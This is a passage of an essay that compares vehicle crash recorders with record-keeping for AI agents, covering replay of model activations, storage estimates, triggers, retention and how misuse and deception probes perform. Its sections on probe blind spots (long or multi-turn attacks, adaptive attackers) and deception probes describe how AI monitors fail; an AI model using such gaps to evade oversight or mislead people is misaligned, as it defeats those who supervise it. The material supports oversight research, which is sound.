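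The number of samples for each element is the rate multiplied by the duration, plus one for the initial reading. The old rule required 2 × 5 + 1 = 11 samples, and the new one requires 10 × 20 + 1 = 201, an increase of 190. The change affects seven elements: speed, throttle and brake, which are compulsory, and engine speed, anti-lock braking, stability control and steering, which are covered only if the manufacturer records them. At one byte per sample, recording all seven takes 190 × 7 = 1,330 additional bytes per crash event. Recording only the three compulsory elements takes 190 × 3 = 570 additional bytes.

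GM's estimate was much larger. It said its newest recorder would go from about 720 bytes per event to 8,260, because the recorder saves 46 pre-crash elements and GM would prefer to sample them all at the same rate. NHTSA answered that the rule covers at most seven of those elements, and that recorders with mixed sampling rates already exist. Both calculations can be right, because a small legal minimum can still require a large engineering change if the maker's system treats all its data alike.

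### Compulsory recorders in Europe and China

EU Regulation 2019/2144 makes recorders compulsory, while US law leaves the choice to the manufacturer. The EU requirement has applied to new types of car and light van since 6 July 2022 and to all new cars and light vans since 7 July 2024. UN Regulation 160 supplies the technical requirements. It requires 23 pre-crash elements, whereas Part 563 requires 15 elements in total, including some that describe the crash itself. An updated version of the UN regulation took effect in July 2024 and adds elements for modern safety technologies.

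China has its own national standard, GB 39732-2020. According to SAE's comments to NHTSA, the rules in China, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Russia all require at least five seconds of pre-crash data at two samples a second. The new US window will be four times as long and sampled five times as often. European investigators will get a shorter recording, but with more kinds of data and from every new car.

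These differences matter less in practice because a manufacturer that sells the same model in several markets has good reason to build for the strictest combination of rules. Honda, for example, told NHTSA that it had designed its recorders to satisfy the American, Chinese and UN rules together. Frontier AI developers would have a similar incentive because they also offer the same models in many countries.

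### A separate log of who was in control

Investigators cannot tell from speed and brake readings alone whether a person or a machine was driving, so some regulators and engineers have turned to a second device for automated vehicles. The UN's version is the Data Storage System for Automated Driving, and SAE has a comparable specification, J3197. Bosch, which makes recorders and the tools for reading them, recommended such devices to NHTSA to establish who had control before the crash recorder was triggered. A handover can happen minutes before a collision, and a 20-second buffer would have overwritten it by the time of the crash, so the second device has to record each change of control when it happens.

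The same question applies to AI agents. If an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, an investigator will want to know whether a person approved that payment, gave a general permission weeks earlier or was never asked. A log of tool actions can record this in a single field. The developer would not need to save any activations, and software can record an approval with certainty, unlike the internal reason for the error.

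### Choosing a minimum set for AI and revising it

NHTSA could quickly set the minimum data that vehicle recorders must capture because they already saved most of what it wanted. A regulator that took the same approach to frontier models would first have to find out what developers keep now. The required data would probably start with inputs, outputs, tool actions, approvals and the exact model version. Stored activations would be hard to include at first because there is no common practice to standardise.

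The rule for multi-stage airbags suggests a way to handle probe scores. A law could require any developer that runs a misuse probe on a deployed model to keep the probe's scores, threshold and version, without requiring developers to run one. This law would share the weakness of any if-equipped standard, because a developer that didn't want to keep the scores could stop running the probe. Users would then lose a safeguard as well as a record. The airbag rule carried less of this risk because a separate law required the airbags.

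AI transcripts could also carry an equivalent of the clipping flag, which would mark missing content. A transcript can look complete even when it lacks a document that the agent retrieved, or when the software has cut off the start of a long conversation. Requiring these marks would add little work, and they would warn an investigator that a replay may not reproduce the original activations.

A regulator could test whether the minimum is long enough by repeating the first phase of the Virginia Tech study on past AI incidents and counting how many logs begin after the agent's first wrong step. As with cars, the count would show that logs are too short but not how much longer they should be. Working that out would require complete logs, perhaps from customers who had agreed to full logging or from a developer's own internal use. The comparison SAE wanted would also be worth making. Investigators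 could analyse the same incident from a short log and a long one, and see whether their conclusions differ.

The recorder rule for cars took years to revise. Congress asked for the study in December 2015, and NHTSA delivered the results in September 2018. The agency then had two years to issue a rule, but it did not propose one until June 2022 or publish the final version until December 2024. After a further delay, the longer recording will start to appear in September 2028, nearly 13 years after Congress asked for the study. Developers replace frontier models far more often than that, so an AI statute that fixed the data elements itself would probably be out of date before anyone amended it.

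Congress had also asked only about the length of the recording. Some commenters urged NHTSA to add data on driver-assistance systems, which the National Transportation Safety Board thought necessary for understanding crashes in cars that have them. The agency said this was outside the scope of the rule. Others wanted a new trigger, because a car that hits a pedestrian may not change speed by 8 km/h and so may save no data. NHTSA gave them the same answer. An AI regulator would need authority to change what is recorded and what triggers a recording, as well as its length.

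## What a record of a model's internal state would contain

Suppose a company's AI agent pays a forged invoice. Investigators want to know whether the model's internal state before the payment represented the invoice as genuine or as suspect. What they can learn depends on what the developer kept: the text and tool actions, the materials for a replay, the scores of any probes, or the activations themselves. Replay is by far the cheapest way to examine the internal state, but it works only if the developer has kept the old model and a complete transcript.

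### What each kind of record makes possible

Investigators can use the text and tool actions to follow events in order. They can read the invoice as the agent received it, look for instructions hidden in it, and see when the agent called the payment tool and with what account number. They can also read any doubt mentioned in the written reasoning, but they can't find one that the agent didn't write down.

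The materials for a replay let investigators recompute the activations and inspect them. Investigators can also experiment, for example by deleting a suspicious line from the invoice and checking whether the model still pays. They would have to repeat the run many times, because the choice of tokens is partly random. The essay *The Flight Recorder for AI Agents* suggests zeroing a single internal feature (a pattern in the activations that tracks some concept) during a replay to test whether it influenced the action. Stored activations alone allow neither experiment, because both need a working copy of the model.

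Probe scores show what the developer's monitoring detected at the time. If a fraud probe gave the invoice a high score and the payment still went through, the fault may lie in the threshold or in what the system did next, and the score alone may not show which. In one design that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini, the system passes inputs with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to a larger model to classify. An investigator would need both thresholds and the larger model's classification to reconstruct such a decision. A fraud score is also little use to someone who later wants to look for another property.

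If a developer deletes a model, its saved activations only partly make up for the loss. Existing probes would still work on them, but new probes would be harder to train, because they need labelled activations from the same model and only the saved ones would be left.

### How much space the records take

For each token, the size of a full activation record is the number of layers, times the length of each layer's list of numbers, times the bytes per number. Leading American developers keep their models' layer counts and list lengths secret, but DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives them for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with published weights. The model has 61 layers, each with a list of 7,168 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes 61 × 7,168 × 2 = 874,496 bytes, or about 0.87 MB.

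Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's interfaces for software developers were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, or about 46 trillion a day. The last column below shows how much data a service of that size would have to store if its model had V4-Pro's dimensions.

| What the developer keeps | Per token | 10,000-token session | One day of service |
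|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, all 61 layers | 0.87 MB | 8.7 GB | 40 million TB |
| Activations, one layer | 14 kB | 143 MB | 660,000 TB |
| Ten probe scores per token | 20 bytes | 200 kB | 920 TB |
| Text | about 4 bytes | about 40 kB | about 180 TB |

The activations would fill about 1.3 million 30 TB hard drives a day. A larger model, with 126 layers and lists of 16,384 numbers, would need more storage, at 4.1 MB per token or 41 GB for a 10,000-token session. Traffic is also growing quickly, and Google's figure had more than quadrupled in a year. No regulator could reasonably ask for all of this, but a developer could afford to save one layer, or even all of them, for a small share of sessions.

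A rule would also have to define "activations", and a definition written for one architecture might leave out part of the next. V4-Pro passes four parallel lists from layer to layer and mixes them into one list of 7,168 numbers as each layer's input. The 0.87 MB figure includes only the mixed list, and saving all four parallel lists would take 3.5 MB per token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter open model released in July 2026, layers can also read the states of earlier layers through an attention score.

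Keeping the model takes far less space than keeping its activations. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights would fill 3.2 TB at two bytes each, about as much as the full activations of 370 sessions of 10,000 tokens. DeepSeek stores many of the weights in a more compact form, so the actual size is smaller.

DeepSeek's engineers faced a similar choice between storing and recomputing. Their servers save some internal data to disk so that requests with the same opening text don't repeat the work. One type of entry was about eight times larger than the rest, and the engineers built options to save every entry, save some at intervals, or save none and recompute. They found that saving every entry suited solid-state drives poorly, because the system would write a lot of data and read little of it back. An archive of activations would have the same problem on a larger scale, because hardly any sessions lead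 to an investigation.

### Replay, step by step

A replay of the invoice session would go as follows.

1. The investigator assembles the tokens the model received and produced: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, the invoice, the results of tool calls, and the model's own output, including its written reasoning.
2. The developer loads the same version of the model, with any adapters. These are small sets of extra weights that customise a model for one customer or task. The developer also restores any intervention that was active, such as numbers added to the activations to steer the model's behaviour.
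3. The software feeds in the whole sequence at once. The model originally had to write its answer one token at a time, but now every token is known and the software can process them in parallel. Engineers call this prefill. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, note that it often runs three to five times faster than generation.
4. The software saves the activations from the layers of interest and compares the run with whatever evidence survives from the original.
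5. The investigator applies probes to the activations, or changes the input and runs the model again.

The amount of computation is small. At roughly two operations per active weight per token, a 10,000-token session on V4-Pro takes about 10<sup>15</sup> operations. Current AI chips can do that in seconds, although it takes several chips to hold the model's weights.

In step 3, the investigator feeds the model its original tokens because, if the model generated the answer again, one different token could change everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which the same input, run 1,000 times through Qwen3-235B, produced 80 different outputs, even though the software always picked the most likely token. Replaying fixed tokens keeps the text the same, though small numerical differences remain.

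### How closely a replay matches the original

The differences come from rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds off each 0.4 in turn. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they also add many more numbers, and the order can change from run to run. Servers process many users' requests together in batches. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the calculation for one request may depend on which other requests share the server at that moment.

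This qualifies Gao's argument that activations are a function of the input. The input determines them exactly only if the arithmetic is done the same way each time, and on a busy server it usually isn't. The effect could be larger in mixture-of-experts models such as V4-Pro, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Karvonen and colleagues note that when experts have limited capacity, other users' requests can affect which experts process a token.

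Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, ran a test that closely resembles a replay. They had a model generate a response token by token, then fed the prompt and the response so far into a separate copy of the software and compared the two sets of raw scores for the next token at 384 positions. They used two small models and two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. Both programs have modes meant to give consistent results, and the researchers tried each mode with two versions of the attention code, FA3 and Triton. A position counted as a match only if the scores agreed in every binary digit.

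| Software and mode | Llama 3.1 8B, matches out of 384 | Gemma 3 4B, matches out of 384 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, consistent mode, FA3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, consistent mode, Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, default | 59 | 5 |
| SGLang, consistent mode, FA3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, consistent mode, Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

The researchers designed their own serving program, Vosti, to be deterministic and checked it with formal proofs. It shows that exact replay is possible, at least for small models on one type of chip. Vosti generated text faster than vLLM's consistent mode but slower than either program's default, so a legal requirement for exact replay would probably raise the cost of running a model. DeepSeek has also built software for V4 that gives each token the same result whatever else is in the batch, and reports little loss of speed. It built this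 mainly for debugging and stable training. But a replay needs prefill to match generation, and Qin and colleagues found that consistency across batches does not guarantee this.

An inexact replay may still be good enough. Qin and colleagues counted any difference as a mismatch, even one in the last binary digit. Karvonen and colleagues compared tokens, which is closer to what an investigator would notice. A second copy of the model predicted each token of an existing response, using the same random seed (the number that fixes the software's random choices). Over 98% of tokens matched. Where they differed, there were typically only two or three candidate tokens.

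Neither test measured how much a replay changes a probe's score, which is the figure a regulator would most want. A simple probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, so tiny changes in them should usually change the score only slightly. Even a slight change could move a score across the threshold if it was already close.

A 98% token match is also weaker evidence of a faithful replay than it seems. Karvonen and colleagues often saw more than 95% of tokens match even when they deliberately introduced a minor fault, such as storing the model's working memory at lower precision. They needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to distinguish that fault from ordinary rounding.

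An investigator can get a faster answer by comparing activations. The developer multiplies a token's activation by a fixed random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few, and saves these as a fingerprint. After a replay, the investigator computes a fingerprint the same way and measures the distance between the two. Two tokens were enough to detect a model with four-bit weights. The hardest comparison, across two types of chip, took 7.25 bytes per token, or about 73 kB for a 10,000-token session.

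A fingerprint holds too few numbers to reveal much by itself, so it is mainly useful for checking whether to trust a replay. It also can't prove that a conversation took place, because a dishonest developer could write a false transcript, run it through the model and save the matching fingerprints. To prevent this, a rule could require developers to seal each record when the session ends, for example by filing a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) with an outside body.

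### What breaks a replay

If a developer deletes a model's weights, no one can rerun the model to reconstruct its internal states. Storing a few terabytes for each version is cheap, but developers would also have to protect every retired model against theft. They would also need to know which version a customer used. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists a preview of DeepSeek-V4-Pro from April 2026 and a final release from August. If a log entry gave only the product's name, an investigator would not know which of the two to load.

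Missing context is probably the most common problem for agents. When a long session approaches the limit of what a model can read at once, the agent's software often replaces earlier messages with a summary, a process called compaction. Some systems also drop old written reasoning between turns. Replaying the full chat history would then give the model different input from what it received when it acted. The record has to contain the exact input to each call, including any summary. The software can save space by storing only the changes since the previous call.

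Changes to the serving software are harder to undo. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that a different chip, driver or software library can change the low-level arithmetic. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues found that switching to another standard serving program caused discrepancies about as large as those from one of the faults they had deliberately introduced. Developers can archive the software, but they can't keep every old chip working.

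Faults in the serving software can also cause an incident, even when the model itself is working properly. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped the system from picking the most likely tokens, which sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A replay would help expose such a bug because it would show the model giving a high probability to one token and the software choosing another.

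An unlogged intervention is the hardest of these to discover. If the developer was steering the model's activations for some users, a replay without the steering would run without errors but give a misleading result. Fingerprints could show that the replay differed from the original run, but not why.

### What should trigger a permanent record

*The Flight Recorder for AI Agents* proposes recording activations with a trigger much like the one in a car's data recorder. The system would normally keep summaries, then switch to full capture for a set number of steps after a warning sign. It would therefore lack full activations for the steps that led up to the warning. This gap matters less if replay works, because the developer can recompute activations from any point in a saved transcript. The trigger would then only need to stop the transcript from being deleted on schedule.

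The most obvious trigger is a flag from a misuse classifier, which is automatic and immediate but fails when the classifier fails. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, so an attack that gets past the probe would also leave no permanent record. Their probes examine what users send, not what the model writes, so they could easily miss an agent that does harm while carrying out an innocent request. Part 563 avoids this dependence on the safety system, because a large enough change in velocity saves the data even if the airbag wrongly fails to fire.

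Tool actions with outside effects could play the same role for AI. These include sending a payment, deleting files, publishing code or changing who has access to an account. Ordinary software can detect these actions without judging the model's intentions. Paying the forged invoice would trigger a record, whether or not anyone suspected fraud. But a busy agent takes many such actions, nearly all routine, so the rule would need a list of serious ones or a minimum payment value. This trigger also misses harm done through words alone, such as dangerous medical advice.

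An incident report can cover any kind of harm that somebody notices, but it usually comes late. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example of the financial agent, a client's complaint would help only if the sessions from weeks earlier still existed. A report should therefore also stop deletion of related sessions, such as earlier ones from the same account or others that used the same stored documents.

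A law could combine all three and add a small random sample of sessions that triggered nothing. Reviewers could use the sample to estimate how much the triggers miss, which they can't do from flagged sessions alone.

### How long unflagged sessions should last

How long to keep records depends mostly on how long people take to notice and report harm. A regulator could collect those delays from past incidents and choose a period that covers 90% of them, as NHTSA did with the length of crash recordings. Until it had the data, 90 days would be a reasonable starting point. That is long enough for harm that develops over several weeks, and half as long as the EU will require logs from high-risk systems to be kept.

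Storage is not the main obstacle. At Google's October volume, 90 days of text would come to about 17,000 TB, which fits on fewer than 600 of the 30 TB drives, before backups. The stronger reason to delete unflagged sessions is that they contain private conversations. (Activations would offer no protection here, because researchers can recover some of a user's text from them.)

Developers should keep records of flagged sessions for longer. Five years would match the EU code's rule for incident documentation. They must keep a version's weights as long as the session records that depend on them, so the retention period for weights should start when the version stops serving users, not when it is released. DeepSeek released the final version of V4-Pro less than four months after the preview. At that pace, a complaint made on the 80th day could easily lead to an investigation of a model that the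 developer had already replaced.

### An example of a minimum record

The record below has 14 fields, close to the 15 data elements that Part 563 requires. Most of the fields are text or settings that a developer's systems must already handle to run the model.

| Field | Contents | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and times | Session, account and call numbers, with the time of each call | Puts events in order and links related sessions |
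| Model version | Hash of the weights, tokenizer version and any adapters | Identifies the model to load |
| Serving setup | Software build, chip type and numerical precision | Helps to reproduce the arithmetic |
| Input to each call | Exact tokens, including the system prompt, retrieved documents and any summary from compaction | Supplies the input for a replay |
| Output | Exact tokens, including written reasoning | Completes the replay and shows what the user received |
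| Sampling settings | Random seed, and the settings that control how the software picks tokens | Shows whether the software picked tokens as intended |
| Interventions | Steering, output filters and switches between models | Prevents a misleading replay |
| Tool actions | Tool, parameters, result and time | Shows effects outside the conversation |
| Approvals | Who approved an action, when, and how broad the permission was | Shows who was in control |
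| Probe results, if the developer runs probes | Scores, thresholds, probe version and the system's response | Shows what monitoring picked up |
| Activation fingerprints | A few bytes for a sample of tokens | Tests whether a replay is faithful |
| Gaps | Marks where content is missing or cut off | Warns that a replay may be unreliable |
| Trigger | What caused the permanent save, and when | Explains why the record exists |
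| Seal | Hash of the whole record, lodged outside the company | Reveals later changes |

Fingerprints are the only required field that developers would have to take from the activations while the model runs, which would mean modifying their serving software. A first version of the rule could omit fingerprints and rely on seeds and tokens to check replays, but detecting a subtle mismatch would then require much longer transcripts. Developers would have to record probe results only if they ran probes, so the recording requirement would not oblige them to run any.

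The regulator would also need to test whether these records work, as crash tests check vehicle recorders. An inspector could pick saved sessions at random, including some from retired models, have the developer replay them, and check how many tokens the replay predicts correctly and how much the fingerprints have changed. Regular tests would reveal a deleted model or an incomplete transcript before an investigator needed the records.

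## How probes work and how often they are wrong

Google and Anthropic already run probes on real users' conversations to catch misuse. Anthropic has a larger model check the conversations its probe flags, and Google's researchers got their best results the same way. A probe on its own misses some harmful requests, and harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate probe raises many more false alarms than true ones. Probes that look for deception by the model itself are further from routine use.

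### From activations to a score

The simplest kind of probe is a linear probe. Its developer picks one layer, usually near the middle of the model, and takes the list of numbers *x* that the model computes there for each token. The probe has a list *w*, with one weight for each number in *x*. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the token's score, *w·x*. For example, with three numbers instead of thousands, *w* = (2, −1, 0.5) and *x* = (1, 3, 4) give a score of 2 − 3 + 2 = 1.

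For a text of *n* tokens, the probe averages the token scores:

score = (*w·x*<sub>1</sub> + *w·x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w·x*<sub>n</sub>) / *n*

The system flags the text if the score is above a threshold. Many probes also add a constant and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1, which doesn't change how they rank texts.

To find *w*, the developer collects texts labelled harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and saves the activations. An algorithm then adjusts the weights in *w* in small steps so that harmful examples score higher and harmless ones lower. The language model stays the same. The result depends on the random starting weights, so Kramár and colleagues trained each of their Gemini probes 100 times and kept the version that did best on a separate set of examples.

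A probe takes little compute to run because the model has already produced the activations it reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-weight version needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier built from the four-billion-weight version needs about eight billion, about 21,000 times as many.

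### Why averaging fails on long inputs

Suppose a system flags a text when the average probe score of its tokens is above zero. A harmful request contains 20 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a text of 100 tokens, the average is (20 × 5 − 80) / 100 = 0.2, so the system flags it. If the same request is in a document of 10,000 tokens, the average is (100 − 9,980) / 10,000, or about −1, so the system doesn't flag it.

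One fix is to take the highest token score instead of the average, which gives 5 in both cases, but a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If one harmless token in 100,000 scored above the threshold at random, about 1% of harmless 1,000-token texts would cause a false alarm. A harmless text of 900,000 tokens would contain about nine such tokens, so it would almost always cause a false alarm.

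Most designs therefore average over a short stretch and take the maximum of those averages. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did this with a moving average in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. At each token, the new average is half the current token's score plus half the previous average, and the highest average in the text becomes the probe's score. The probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. With plain averaging, it did worse than the smallest classifier they tested, which was about 0.6% of the main model's size.

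### Google's tests on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short attack prompts, harmless security questions, synthetic conversations of several turns, and ordinary traffic with personal information removed. Security experts wrote or selected the attack prompts and security questions, and labelled them.

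The researchers deliberately made the test sets different from the training data. The ordinary test prompts came from a different Google product and were all about coding. None of the training prompts were long, but the harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Training on prompts of that length was possible but took 22 times the resources.

The probe the researchers selected for further experiments learns how much weight to give each token, computes weighted averages over ten-token windows and takes the highest average. They compared it with simpler probes and with Gemini models instructed to classify the prompt.

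| | Linear probe, plain average | Linear probe, moving average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary coding prompts | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 16.8% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms: harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| False alarms: harmless long prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
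| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: long attacks | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Weighted error, all test sets | 6.2% | 8.6% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

With plain averaging, the linear probe missed 99% of the long attacks. The moving average fixed this problem but raised the false alarm rate on harmless security conversations to 75%. The selected probe's miss rate and false alarm rate were both lower than these.

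The weighted error in the last row also covers two test sets missing from the table. To calculate it, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts at 50, missed attacks at 5 and false alarms on harmless security questions at 2. A regulator who saw only the selected probe's weighted error of 2.6% would not learn that the probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns.

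Kramár and colleagues describe their best probes as comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in places better than any of the language models. In their results, Flash is slightly ahead, at 2.0%, though the uncertainty is wide enough that "comparable" is fair. The probe's main advantage is its cost, which was over 10,000 times lower than a language model's.

The cascade, in which a language model decides only the cases where the probe's result is unclear, did better still. When the probe passed about 8% of inputs to Flash, the cascade had a lower error rate than either method alone. A cascade that passed on fewer inputs, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, still had a lower error rate than Flash alone. The margins of error again overlap, so the savings are more certain than the gain in accuracy.

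Probe designs are also changing quickly. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and tests programs automatically, to try about 2,500 designs. This closed roughly half the gap between a standard design's performance and the best they thought possible. A law that required a linear probe, or any other specific design, could force developers to keep using it when better ones exist.

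### False alarms in a million sessions

Suppose a service handles a million sessions, 100 of them harmful, and its probe catches 95% of harmful sessions with a false positive rate of 1%. The probe flags 95 harmful sessions and misses five. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, or about 10,000. Fewer than one in 100 flagged sessions is harmful. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flagged session would need about 840 hours.

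In general, if *h* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *c* is the share of harmful sessions the probe catches, and *f* is the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

When *h* is very small, lowering *f* helps far more than raising *c*. Catching all 100 harmful sessions would add only five true alarms, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one false alarm per 10,500 harmless sessions.

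The harm from false alarms depends on what an alarm does. If it ends the session, the service turns away about 10,000 legitimate users for every 95 harmful ones. If it only stops the transcript from being deleted, the service keeps about 1% of its sessions, which is easy to store but preserves nearly 10,000 harmless conversations. A regulator might therefore accept a probe that triggers recording even if its error rate is too high for automatic refusals.

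The catch rate is also much harder to measure than the false positive rate. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so the share of ordinary sessions that a probe flags is a good estimate of its false positive rate. But a random sample of 10,000 sessions from this service would contain about one harmful session, too few to estimate a catch rate. Developers therefore test probes on collections of harmful examples, and the measured catch rate depends heavily on the collection. Google's selected probe caught 97% of the long attacks in its tests but only 74% of those that took several turns.

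### Anthropic's two-stage filter

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the service sends its 10,100 flagged sessions to a slower classifier that also catches 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. About 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. This assumes that the probe and the classifier make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to flag the same harmless sessions, the second check removes fewer false alarms.

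There is some evidence that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes. *Activation Monitoring*, an early study of probes for overseeing language models, found no correlation between their errors. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found a weaker effect at Anthropic, where their probe's scores correlated with a text classifier's, but less than two text classifiers' scores correlated with each other.

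Anthropic first became interested in probes because of cost. It had tested filters that used a separate model to look for dangerous requests, and running Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of each request. In their earlier study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. They cut the cost more than tenfold, without much loss of accuracy, by using the probe to select which prompts to send to a large classifier. They had not yet tested the probes against people trying to defeat them.

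The later system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. While the model writes its answer, a probe reads activations from every layer, because using fewer layers gave worse results. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

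Training the probe was harder because it had to check answers while the model was still writing them. Each label applied to a whole exchange, but a harmful answer can open with the same harmless sentences as an innocent one. The researchers therefore gave more weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single stray score could not stop an answer.

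Anthropic tested the system on real traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where it scored traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier system that ran a classifier on all traffic.

The 0.05% includes any requests that deserved refusal, so the false positive rate was probably no higher than 0.05%, about one-twentieth of the 1% in the example above. But the figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests the system missed, and it applies to a narrow group of topics. If a law required similar filters for fraud, cyberattacks and other harms, each filter would add its own false alarms.

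Some other monitors also need little extra compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. This takes little extra compute because the server still holds the model's earlier computations in memory. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. It also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

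The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it is not directly comparable to a probe's catch rate. The method produces text and involves no probe, so a developer could not use it to satisfy a statute that required "probes", even if it worked better. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting a required level of performance and letting developers choose the method.

### Topic and intent

Probes can often detect a conversation's topic, but the user's purpose is harder to detect. Google's tests included harmless questions that resembled attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers carried out the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax. The selected probe's false positive rate was 0.7% on ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% on these questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 14.1% on the same questions, so the difficulty is not unique to probes.

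False positives would most affect people who work on a dangerous topic for good reasons, such as security staff. An overall false positive rate would hide these errors because such people make up a small share of users, so a regulator would need a separate rate for harmless requests on the same topic. Anthropic's researchers saw a similar effect in science, where their probe flagged more harmless requests than the text classifiers did.

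*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, a NeurIPS paper by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), studied a broader property. It defined an interaction as high-stakes if the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, as with medical or investment advice. This property concerns the situation, and most people in such conversations are doing nothing wrong.

Researchers trained probes to distinguish high-stakes from low-stakes examples, using synthetic data and layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They then tested the probes on six other datasets, which included medical notes, mental health conversations and tool use. The average AUROC was above 0.91, which means that, on average across the datasets, a randomly chosen high-stakes example scored higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one more than 91% of the time.

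With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They considered probes better suited to the first stage of a cascade, where a developer can tolerate more false alarms.

Half of the examples in the test sets were high-stakes. Given 100 high-stakes examples and 100 others, the probe would raise 43 true alarms and one false one, so about 98% of its alarms would be correct. If only 100 of a million sessions had the property being probed for, the same probe would raise 43 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A rule that required developers to report only the share of correct alarms on a balanced test would therefore make nearly any probe look reliable.

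One error involved a message from someone who had used an emergency exit to collect a food delivery and wondered whether that was wrong. The probe classified the message as high-stakes, but the classification changed when the researchers removed the word "emergency". The probe had apparently learned to associate the word with danger even where the rest of the sentence made it harmless.

The labels came from another language model, GPT-4o, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. People who checked the labels mostly agreed with them. But if the law required such probes, someone would have to decide whose definition of high stakes to use, because a probe trained on that definition will reproduce it, including its mistakes.

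In some cases, no probe could identify the user's purpose. If a security engineer and a criminal send the same text to the same model, the probe gives both practically the same score, because the activations depend on the input. A better probe can make fuller use of the conversation, but the developer would need outside evidence, such as the customer's identity, to tell the two people apart.

### Probes for deception

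A misuse probe looks for harmful requests from users or harmful answers from the model. A deception probe looks for signs that the model is misleading someone, even if its text looks innocent.

The best-known positive result is *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., ICML 2025). McKenzie and colleagues describe it as showing that probes can reliably detect deception across diverse datasets. They also mention earlier reasons for caution, including a 2024 study by Levinstein and Herrmann in which truthfulness probes failed simple tests on new kinds of statement.

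In later results, probe accuracy depends strongly on the model. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether linear probes could distinguish deceptive from honest arguments that Llama and Qwen models gave for answers to factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, but they were right 70–80% of the time on models with more than seven billion, and over 90% of the time on versions trained to reason.

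The trend is encouraging for frontier models, which are far larger. But the tests used short arguments about factual questions, where a probe might detect false claims rather than attempts to mislead. A model can repeat a mistake without trying to mislead, and it can also mislead with carefully chosen true statements.

A probe with 90% accuracy would raise far too many false alarms on ordinary traffic. If it erred equally often on honest and deceptive answers, it would wrongly flag about 100,000 of every million honest ones. It could still help an investigator compare a few suspicious sessions, where false alarms are manageable.

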